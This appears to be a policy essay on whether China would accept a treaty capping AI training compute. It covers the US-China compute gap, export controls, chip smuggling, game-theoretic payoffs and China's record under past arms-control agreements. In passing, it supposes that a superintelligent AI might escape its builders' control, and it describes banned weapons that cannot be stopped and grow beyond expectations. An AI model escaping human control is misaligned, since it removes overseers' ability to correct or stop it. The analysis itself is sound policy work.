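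These events don't yet show that Chinese companies released open models because they were behind. They published their largest models just as the gap was narrowing, which is the opposite of what that theory predicts. But no Chinese model has taken the overall lead, so the theory hasn't been fully tested. The top-ten threshold would give officials a way to act when one does, because it tightens as a model approaches the frontier. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concluded that Beijing was not stopping the outflow of models but was making clear that it could.

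### What a cap would do to open release

A treaty that limited training would also have to address publication. If a Chinese company released a model just below the cap, anyone with hidden chips could train it further without having to repeat most of the work. Scher and colleagues expect very small clusters to be difficult to detect. Negotiators might therefore want a lower threshold for publishing a model than for training one. That rule would restrict China more than the United States, whose leading companies seldom publish their best models.

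Ending open releases of the newest models would hurt some companies more than others. Alibaba could keep selling access to Qwen through its own cloud, and MiniMax earns about 70% of its revenue from foreign customers who already use its models that way. Zhipu would have more trouble, since over 60% of its revenue comes from installing models on customers' own machines. Companies that publish their models because they lack the chips to run them for users would lose foreign users unless they could get more chips. Beijing would also have to explain to developing countries why it had stopped sharing the newest models, after making openness a large part of its appeal to them.

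These companies and officials would have reasons to resist a cap, but their losses might not be enough to make Beijing refuse one. A treaty could leave all existing models in use. If it also stopped American companies from training better ones, the Chinese models already released would stay competitive for longer. The October draft distinguishes publishing a model from selling access to it, so Chinese regulators have begun to build the registers and licences that a publication limit would need.

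The draft also weakens the sceptical view that China refused to sign the Seoul statement in 2024 because Beijing avoids numerical thresholds. Two years later, its own ministries proposed one, measured in FLOP. That threshold applies to exports, is a hundred times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, and is one Beijing can change at any time. Still, the proposal makes it harder for Chinese officials to argue that training compute is too crude a measure to base regulation on.

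Delay would also make a cap harder to enforce, because each stronger open model gives anyone trying to evade the cap a better starting point. Someone evading a cap signed in 2024 would have had to start from much weaker open models than those available at the end of 2026. A cap agreed later would therefore need closer inspection to achieve the same protection.

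## The computing gap and China's incentive to accept a cap

Advocates of a treaty argue that China, being behind, has more reason than the United States to want a cap, because a country that expects to lose a race gives up less by stopping it. The argument depends on how far China trails in computing power, how soon it could catch up, and what terms a cap would lock in.

### The size of the gap

Researchers usually measure AI compute in H100-equivalents, which express the speed of any AI chip as a multiple of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is roughly an eighth of the world's AI compute, counting smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch AI estimates that gave the United States about 70% of the world total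 and China about 15%, or nearly five to one. It also cites RAND, an American research organisation, which thought the American advantage in high-performance clusters could be as large as ten to one.

China isn't short of buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and projects 56 in the United States by the end of 2026. Those figures cover data centres of every kind, and published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. But if the ratio between the two countries is roughly right, China mainly lacks good chips and could close part of the gap fairly quickly if it got them.

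The most detailed comparison of single sites concerns Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei runs one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Horinger had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. For *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) bought satellite images, identified the cooling units on each building and estimated how much heat those units could remove, which indicates how much power the computers inside can use. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were in the racks. They estimated that Horinger had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The 90% confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus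 2's capacity.

Colossus 2 has 14 times Horinger's capacity, but the United States has about five times China's, and Horinger holds about 3% of ChinaTalk's total for China. The ratio between sites matters most for the largest training run a company could attempt in one place, while the national ratio is a better guide to how many experiments a country's laboratories can run and how many users they can serve.

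The gap between the largest sites will probably grow. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about 1.7 times its level in August 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the record would rise about sixfold over the same 18 months.

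A newer Chinese site may be bigger than Horinger. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reported in July that Zhipu had finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips and had switched part of it on. If it matched Horinger's computing power per megawatt, the full site would hold almost 480,000 H100-equivalents, about 40% of Colossus 2. Filling it with 910Cs would take over 600,000 chips, roughly 70% of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026, so the site is probably far from full.

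### Huawei's output and quality

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, so its output is a rough guide to how much computing power China could have without American chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Somala and Bye's longer report for Epoch AI breaks down the difference.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
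|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Transistors per square millimetre, best process in use | 113 million | 224 million |

The immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, while half of the 1.5 million will use a slower kind of memory and the rest will depend on stockpiled or smuggled parts. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In Epoch's optimistic scenario, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most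 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. Huawei partly makes up for this by linking thousands of chips into one system, but its software is immature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia.

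There is some evidence on the other side. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a domestic cluster of 50,000 chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible. If Meituan is right, Chinese chips are already good enough for large training runs, though still scarce.

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia exaggerates the gap between the two countries, because China has other chip designers and still obtains some Nvidia chips, while Nvidia sells to much of the world. Some American accounts exaggerate it further. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei producing less than half as much as Nvidia. Epoch's figures imply that a hundredfold increase would put Huawei at nearly four times Nvidia's 2026 output.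 The Council may have started from an older, much lower estimate of Huawei's production.

### Export controls after November 2026

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but in 2025 it agreed to license an older Nvidia chip, the H200. Few arrived at first. In July, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that Jeffrey Kessler, an American commerce official, had told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong.

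Beijing was partly responsible. According to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026), Chinese officials planned to let leading AI companies buy a limited number of H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, and only after the companies explained how many they needed and why. Officials wanted to protect China's own chip industry. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent had begun by August, but most of the chips Washington had licensed for each company had to stay outside the mainland.

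Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At about $31,000 each, the price of an H100 in MIRI's draft treaty, $2.4 billion would buy about 77,000 chips, nearly enough for another Horinger. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported doubts about the future of the licensing agreement that Washington and Beijing had negotiated.

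Beijing rationed the best chips it could legally buy, which a government racing to build superintelligence would hardly have done. It evidently cared more about having its own chip industry than about narrowing the computing gap in 2026. This fits the view that China is not racing yet, but it also suggests that Beijing is preparing for a long contest in which nobody can cut off its chip supply.

Washington tightened its controls the same week. Chinese companies had been able to rent restricted chips in other countries, because the rules covered shipping a chip to China but not using one over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced an end to that arrangement. ("Super intelligence" here again just means AI.) The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting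 GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms, which took effect on 19 November:

- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.
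- Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are mostly exempt.

The rule is already affecting the market. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled, and it thinks Chinese laboratories may train their models at home and run the finished ones overseas (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington enforced the rule (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026).

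These controls reduce China's chance of winning, which should make a cap more attractive to Beijing. They also give Chinese officials a reason to see any cap that Washington proposes as another attempt to hold China back.

### Smuggled chips

SemiAnalysis also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million of them. That is more than a third of ChinaTalk's figure for the whole country.

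The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials began investigating it in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of the company. President Trump suggested the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

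Chip smuggling is weak evidence that China would cheat on a treaty, because the smugglers broke American law, not a promise that Beijing had made. But it does make a treaty harder to verify. A register of chips would have to include hundreds of thousands that their owners have tried to hide, and Beijing would expose Chinese companies to American sanctions by declaring them.

The Horinger study is more encouraging about verification, because a private group measured a large Chinese site from commercial satellite images. Epoch's database covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites, but small clusters would still be hard to find.

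### From computing power to time

A gap in compute can be turned into a gap in time, because AI developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less of it. Suppose the leader has *R* times as much compute as the follower, and better methods make each unit of compute *g* times as productive every year. After *t* years the follower's compute is *g*ᵗ times as productive as it was. The follower reaches the leader's present level when *g*ᵗ equals *R*, which gives

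*t* = ln *R* ÷ ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. With *R* = 10 and *g* = 6, the follower needs about 1.3 years. The table gives the result for other gaps, and for slower progress.

| What is compared | *R* | Years behind if *g* = 6 | Years behind if *g* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
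| American and Chinese shares of world compute | 5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| High-performance clusters (RAND's upper figure) | 10 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | 25 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

A fivefold increase in the compute gap only doubles China's delay, so even a very large American advantage in chips gives the United States a lead of a year or two.

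The formula treats capability as compute multiplied by efficiency, and leaves out data and talent. It also assumes that both sides start with equally good methods, that both devote the same share of their compute to training, and that the follower learns new methods as fast as the leader. The last assumption would fail if an American laboratory used AI to speed up its own research and kept the results secret. The follower's *g* would then be lower than the leader's, and the delay would grow every year.

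It also assumes that the follower's compute stays fixed, which makes the delay look too long. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If China's stock grew that fast too, then combined with the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, its effective compute would grow almost twentyfold a year. A fivefold gap would then delay China by six or seven months, close to the average seven-month lag that Epoch measured between Chinese and American models. But China's stock may be growing more slowly. Tao cites a forecast by the market researcher IDC that implies growth of only about 1.4-fold a year from 2025 to 2028. At that rate, a tenfold gap would delay China by about 13 months.

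By the time the follower reaches the leader's present level, the leader will have moved further ahead. If both sides improve at the same rate, the follower stays the same number of months behind. A delay of a year might hardly matter if AI is like other industrial technologies, but it could decide the contest if the leader used that year to set off an intelligence explosion.

### What a cap is worth to each side

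A simple calculation shows how a government's chance of winning affects its choice. Suppose leading the race is worth 100 to a government, trailing is worth 20, and a cap that both sides keep is worth 60. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. If the government has a probability *p* of leading, racing is worth

100*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 80*p*

on average. This is below 60 when *p* is below 50%, so a government that expects to lose more often than not should prefer the cap.

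Now suppose the government expects a 50% chance that the other side will cheat, which would leave the government trailing. The cap is then worth only 40, the average of 60 and 20, so the government should sign only if its chance of leading without a cap is below 25%.

The risk of disaster, by contrast, makes a cap more attractive. If nobody cheats, but racing has a 10% chance of ending in a disaster worth −200, racing is worth 0.9(20 + 80*p*) − 20, or 72*p* − 2. The government should then prefer the cap unless its chance of leading is above 86%.

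If a rival's cheating also exposes everyone to the same 10% risk of disaster, the other government ends up with −2. The cap is then worth 29 on average, and the threshold is 43%.

| Assumptions | Prefer the cap if the chance of leading is below |
|---|---|
| No cheating, no danger | 50% |
| Rival cheats half the time | 25% |
| 10% chance of disaster from racing | 86% |
| Both | 43% |

Suppose both governments think China has a 20% chance of leading and the United States has an 80% chance. China should then accept the cap in all four cases, while the United States should accept it only in the third, where racing is dangerous and nobody cheats. On this reasoning, the United States is much more likely to refuse than China.

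If racing carries no risk of disaster, these payoffs never give both governments a reason to sign. A government gains from the cap only if its chance of leading is below 50%, and the two governments' chances add up to 100%. Racing gives the winner and loser 120 between them, and the cap gives each side 60, so the cap only moves value from the likely winner to the likely loser. It creates value if racing could end in disaster or if the race wastes a lot of money.

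A fairly small risk of disaster is enough to make the leader prefer a cap. For a government with an 80% chance of leading, racing is worth 84 if nothing goes wrong, while the cap is worth 60. If a disaster is worth −200, racing becomes worth less than the cap once the chance of disaster passes about 8.5%. That is slightly below the 10% chance of extinction that many experts give, according to Scher and colleagues. But Washington would also need good verification, because it should refuse the cap if it faces the same danger and expects cheating half the time.

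American policy so far is what one would expect of a leading country that does not rate the danger that high. In November 2026 the United States was trying to preserve its advantage in chips and had not proposed a cap.

### How a cap could trap China

The calculation values a kept cap at 60 for both sides, which favors the advocates' argument, because a cap signed while China is behind could keep it behind permanently. Suppose instead that a kept cap were worth 45 to China and 75 to the United States. China should then sign only if its chance of leading is below 31%. If China also saw a 50% chance that the United States would cheat, the threshold would fall to about 16%, and China would refuse if its chance of leading were 20%.

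Whether a cap freezes the gap depends on what it limits. A ceiling on the size of a training run would apply equally to both countries and stop the United States from using its biggest data centres for the largest runs, where its advantage is greatest. American companies would still have more chips for experiments and for serving customers. A freeze on the number of chips in each country would preserve the whole advantage. MIRI's draft combines a low ceiling on training with restrictions on better chips, so China would gain equality in new models but have to stop trying to catch up in hardware. If a treaty did not restrict the chip industry, China could use the pause to improve its position, and the United States would have more reason to refuse.

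Published Chinese views suggest suspicion of any cap that would lock in a ranking of countries. Beijing has demanded equal rules, and the South China Morning Post article calls for equal terms on compute. Neither position rules out a cap, but both imply that Beijing would judge one by whether it left China permanently in second place.

Chinese writers also seem to rate China's chances higher than American estimates of its hardware would suggest. Guo and colleagues, for example, wrote as if China could soon catch up or take the lead, and so did Yu Xiaohui. Both articles appeared under official auspices, where optimism is normal, so Xi's private estimate could be lower. If Xi believes the articles and puts China's chance of leading at 40%, China should still accept a cap worth 60 but refuse one worth 45.

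China has some reason to hope it can catch up. Epoch describes how export controls could help Huawei in the long run by pushing Chinese laboratories to use its chips, which would give its engineers the feedback they need to fix the software. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits, which would fit in more transistors without the machines that China cannot buy, though the first Ascend chip made this way isn't due until 2030. A leadership that plans in decades might accept several years in second place to keep the chance of catching up. China has made a similar choice before, when it refused to limit its nuclear forces while they were much smaller than America's.

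How bad Beijing thinks it would be to come second matters just as much. If it expects AI to resemble the internet, where a country can do very well without being first, trailing might be worth 50 instead of 20, and the original threshold would drop from 50% to 20%. A trailing country therefore has the strongest incentive to sign when its government believes in superintelligence and expects to lose, but there is little evidence that Beijing believes in superintelligence.

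### If compute does not decide the race

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with under 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier, and outside estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains in capability, although compute was still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

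China already has enough hardware for a training run of that size. Epoch puts Horinger's theoretical speed at 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. Suppose Huawei trained a model in 16-bit arithmetic, at half that speed, and achieved 30% of the theoretical rate:

10²⁶ ÷ (0.3 × 8 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 4.2 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 48 days

DeepSeek's trouble with R2 suggests that a real training run might take much longer or fail. But a Chinese laboratory that knew Anthropic's methods would not need a cluster the size of Colossus to use them. The American advantage in chips would still let Anthropic run many more experiments to discover the next method, though it is harder to estimate how many months of lead that would give.

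This weakens the argument that China should want a cap because it lacks compute. If ideas matter more than chips, China's chance of leading is higher than the ratio of five or ten to one implies, and ideas cross borders more easily than data centres do. The disclosure also affects what kind of cap would be worth signing. A ceiling of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which China's October export draft would start to apply, would have permitted most of Anthropic's models from 2026. With efficiency rising sixfold a year, a run at that ceiling in two years would match one 36 times as large today.

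A much lower ceiling would bind, but it would be easier to break. MIRI's draft would ban training at 10²⁴ operations, which Horinger could reach in about half a day on the same assumptions. To enforce such a limit, inspectors would have to monitor what the chips were doing inside both Chinese and American data centres, because counting chips or watching buildings from space would not be enough.

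## China's record under earlier treaties and declarations

A low cap on training would put inspectors inside Chinese data centres, so China's past treatment of inspectors and limits matters. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire says China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments, but gives no examples of broken ones. McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council, expects Beijing to treat any limit on its AI as a form of arms control. China's record is mixed, and parts of it are better than McGuire suggests.

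### Non-proliferation and chemical weapons

China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1992, more than twenty years after it took effect. The treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967, and China qualified with its test of 1964. Like the other four, China promised not to help other countries get nuclear weapons and to negotiate towards disarmament. It did not have to destroy any warheads or stop building them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can visit only civilian sites that China has offered for inspection. The United States also closes its military sites to them.

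In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 magnets for machines that enrich uranium. The United States threatened sanctions, and in 1996 China promised not to help nuclear sites closed to international inspectors. American officials said they had no evidence that China's government had knowingly approved the sale. The State Department's annual compliance report (2025) has entries under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for Burma, North Korea, Iran and Syria, but none for China.

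China was an original member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. It declared a former weapons programme, which it said it had already dismantled, and opened its chemical industry to the treaty's inspectors, who have since made hundreds of visits. This is the best precedent for foreign inspection of Chinese commercial sites, but the visits were routine and covered only plants China had declared. Any member may also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but none ever has, so nobody knows whether China would open a site it wanted to hide. American law lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds.

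Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports that Chinese research on toxins and drug-based agents left the State Department unable to decide whether China was fully meeting its chemical weapons obligations. The department also found China in breach of the biological weapons treaty, which has no inspectors. These are a rival's judgements, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized the 2020 edition of the department's report for offering little evidence. The United States itself finished destroying its stockpile in 2023, eleven years after the chemical weapons treaty's extended deadline.

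China's openness to chemical weapons inspections is only modest evidence that it would accept inspections of AI data centres. Chemical weapons were of little use to China by the 1990s, and inspectors learn few secrets at a pesticide plant. They could learn much more valuable ones at a data centre that trains frontier models.

### The test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the clearest case of China accepting a limit while it was behind. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, however small. China signed it in September 1996, two months after its last acknowledged test, and says it has not tested since. It had carried out 45 tests, while the United States had carried out more than 1,000 and learned far more from them, so the ban locked in an American advantage. But China kept testing during the negotiations and held out for requiring 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive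 council to approve any on-site inspection, instead of a bare majority of 26.

Neither China nor the United States has ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It will take effect only when nine more countries ratify it, according to the treaty's preparatory organisation (CTBTO, 2026). Until then, monitors can use a worldwide network of sensors but cannot demand an inspection.

The lack of inspections has left an American accusation unresolved. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes a speech in which Thomas DiNanno, an undersecretary of state, accused China of testing a nuclear device on 22 June 2020 and of hiding explosions by setting them off in large underground cavities. *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (Arms Control Association, 2026) gives the alleged yield as equivalent to 10 tons of TNT.

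The sensors did record two tiny seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, but the CTBTO could not tell what had caused them. Its network can identify nuclear explosions only above about 500 tons of TNT. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the charge. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive either way. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. Trump had said in October 2025 that the United States would do so.

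Explosions inside cavities are harder for sensors to detect. Liang cites a 2012 report by America's National Academies, which estimated that a cavity in rock would reduce the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40. On that estimate, a fully muffled explosion of 200 to 400 tons would look like one of about 10 tons. If China did cheat, it did so below the level that the monitors could reliably detect. Anyone cheating on a compute cap would probably also try to avoid detection, by using clusters too small for satellites to find.

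The United States' own commitment to the nuclear test ban treaty has weakened. It has observed a voluntary moratorium on testing since 1992, but the Senate voted against ratifying the treaty in 1999. In October 2026 the American mission to the United Nations called the norm against testing an "illusion created by an unverifiable treaty".

CNN reported that month that the two governments had discussed visits to each other's test sites and that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied the laboratory proposal to the Arms Control Association's journal. Valerio and McCarthy (2026), in *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months*, report that China has detained the American seismologist Youlin Chen on spying charges since November 2024. The case may be unrelated to the alleged test, but it could discourage independent scientists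 from helping to check compliance with a treaty.

### Refusing numerical limits

China has never accepted a limit on how many nuclear weapons it may have. When Trump's first administration invited it into three-way talks with Russia, China said the two larger powers must make deep cuts first. Fu Cong, a senior Chinese diplomat, said in 2020 that China would gladly join if the United States cut its arsenal to the size of China's.

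China then used its freedom to build more nuclear warheads. In 2020, the Pentagon estimated that China had a stockpile in the low 200s. *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* (Feng, 2026) gives an estimate of about 620 warheads and a Pentagon forecast of more than 1,000 by the end of the decade. The United States has roughly 3,700.

American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China suspended further talks the following July. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who gave American weapons sales to Taiwan as the reason. An AI agreement that depended on regular meetings could be interrupted in the same way.

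Beijing's position may have softened in November 2026, when Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia met in Shenzhen. They agreed to discuss reducing nuclear risks but set no limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi's statement did not repeat the usual demand that the others cut first. That morning Trump had told Fox News that China was willing to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. If Trump described the offer accurately, Beijing was no longer demanding equality, because the United States would still have had about 1,700 warheads, nearly three times China's present number. But Feng thinks that Beijing uses the promise of talks to win concessions and does not intend to change its nuclear plans.

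China's refusal is ordinary behaviour for a weaker nuclear power. Britain and France have stayed out of the limits that Washington and Moscow set for each other, and the Soviet Union accepted its first limits on long-range missiles only when it was close to parity. The United States accepted numerical limits for decades, but with a rival of about its own strength. The last treaty setting those limits, New START, expired in February 2026.

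McGuire instead attributes China's attitude to its never having gone through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first nuclear agreements nine months after that crisis. But China had a serious nuclear scare in 1969, when border fighting with the Soviet Union made its leaders fear an attack and leave Beijing. They responded by preparing for war rather than seeking limits. A frightening AI incident might therefore not push Beijing towards a treaty as reliably as McGuire's comparison implies.

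The nuclear comparison also has limits. A few hundred warheads are enough to deter an attack, so China could refuse a treaty and still be fairly safe in third place. It might not be safe in second place in a race to superintelligence. A superintelligent AI might also escape the control of the country that built it, which is not a risk with warheads.

### How scientists caught illegal CFC-11 production

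CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, damages the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased it out. China joined the treaty in 1991 and agreed to close a large industry in return for about $150 million from a fund that richer countries paid for. It stopped official production in 2007, ahead of the 2010 deadline for developing countries. The treaty relied mainly on governments to report their own production, not on international inspectors.

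In 2018 American scientists reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than it should have been. Somebody was evidently producing it again. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, found out where in several steps:

1. They compared monitoring stations around the world. Stations outside Asia showed emissions falling, while those at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan recorded growing spikes after 2012.
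2. They used weather data to simulate how plumes of pollution had travelled to those two stations.
3. They worked backwards from the plumes to a map of the likely sources, which lay mainly in the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that China's annual CFC-11 emissions were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. That was 40% to 60% of the estimated global rise. Old foam and fridges leak CFC-11 for decades, but the scientists thought the increase probably came from new, unreported production, according to Nature Asia.

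University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* cites on-the-ground investigations by the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, which reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11. Chinese authorities inspected foam factories and closed some illegal plants, but the quantities they announced were far too small to explain 7,000 tonnes a year. They also promised to monitor the air better, and in 2020 a Chinese court jailed a company manager for using CFC-11.

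The emissions then fell quickly. Scientists using the same two stations estimated them at about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, some 10,000 tonnes a year less than in 2014–2017 and below the level before the rise. Emissions of two related chemicals had dropped one to two years earlier, which suggests that production was already declining during 2017 and 2018. Some factories may therefore have stopped before the story became public, perhaps because of Beijing's domestic campaign against pollution.

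This case supports both sides of the argument about cheating. Chinese companies broke a treaty on an industrial scale for about five years, and Beijing either did not know or did not act. But no evidence emerged that the leadership had ordered the production, and when foreigners published measurements, the government enforced its own law. The foreigners did not need Beijing's permission, because the wind carried the emissions to Korea and Japan.

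The stations could detect only the CFC-11 that had leaked into the air. As much as 112,000 tonnes of additional CFC-11 may remain in foam and other products in eastern China, about four times the extra emissions of 2014–2017. A compute treaty would have a similar problem, since satellites can measure the heat from a data centre but not what its chips have computed. Many small firms bought CFC-11 to save money, whereas only a few laboratories could breach a cap on big training runs. Beijing would find it easier to stop those laboratories, but harder to claim it did not know what they were doing.

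### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying. China agreed to give up a practice that had been very useful to its industry, but no inspectors could check whether it complied, and the only penalty for a violation was whatever Washington chose to impose. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with such theft the year before, and the White House was preparing sanctions.

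The hacking did decline. In 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that successful intrusions by suspected Chinese groups had dropped by about 90% in two years. The decline started in 2014, before the agreement, so the criminal charges and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces probably explain part of it. Some groups may also have become better at hiding.

By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. That December, prosecutors charged two men with stealing business secrets from companies in at least a dozen countries while working with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied it. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and Beijing had less reason to protect the relationship.

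This is probably the best evidence for the claim that China would sign and cheat, because prosecutors blamed a state security service rather than a private factory. But it only concerns unverified promises. The understanding seems to have worked while Beijing expected to be punished for breaking it, and failed when that threat no longer deterred it. A treaty with inspections would be harder to break unnoticed, but it too would need penalties that China still wanted to avoid several years later.

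### Declarations on military AI and autonomous weapons

China has endorsed fewer international statements on military AI over time. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI, each of which produced a non-binding statement. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) describes who endorsed them, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists the endorsers of the latest one.

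| Summit | States endorsing | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, Spain, 2026 | 45 | No | No |

China's decision not to endorse the Seoul text in 2024 is weaker evidence of opposition than it seems. The text asked for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Xi agreed to that principle with Biden two months later. Beijing may have objected to the forum more than to the idea. In 2026 neither China nor the United States endorsed the new text, which no longer mentioned nuclear weapons.

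On weapons that choose their own targets, China has supported a legally binding ban since 2018, but only on a narrow class. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) lists five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

- It carries enough explosive, or has other means, to kill.
- It works without any human intervention or control throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
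- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

A weapon must have all five characteristics to fall under the ban, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) points out. Few armies would want a weapon that they could not stop and that might kill their own soldiers. An attack drone with an off switch would remain legal, even if it selected people to kill without human approval. The working paper would let each country decide on its own safeguards for acceptable weapons.

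A ban on superintelligence drafted in the same way would forbid only a system that nobody could switch off, and any laboratory could claim that its own system had a switch. More encouragingly, *China's position on autonomous weapons* traces the fifth characteristic to China's 2018 proposal. Chinese diplomats were therefore describing machines that develop beyond human expectations eight years before *Qiushi* printed its warning.

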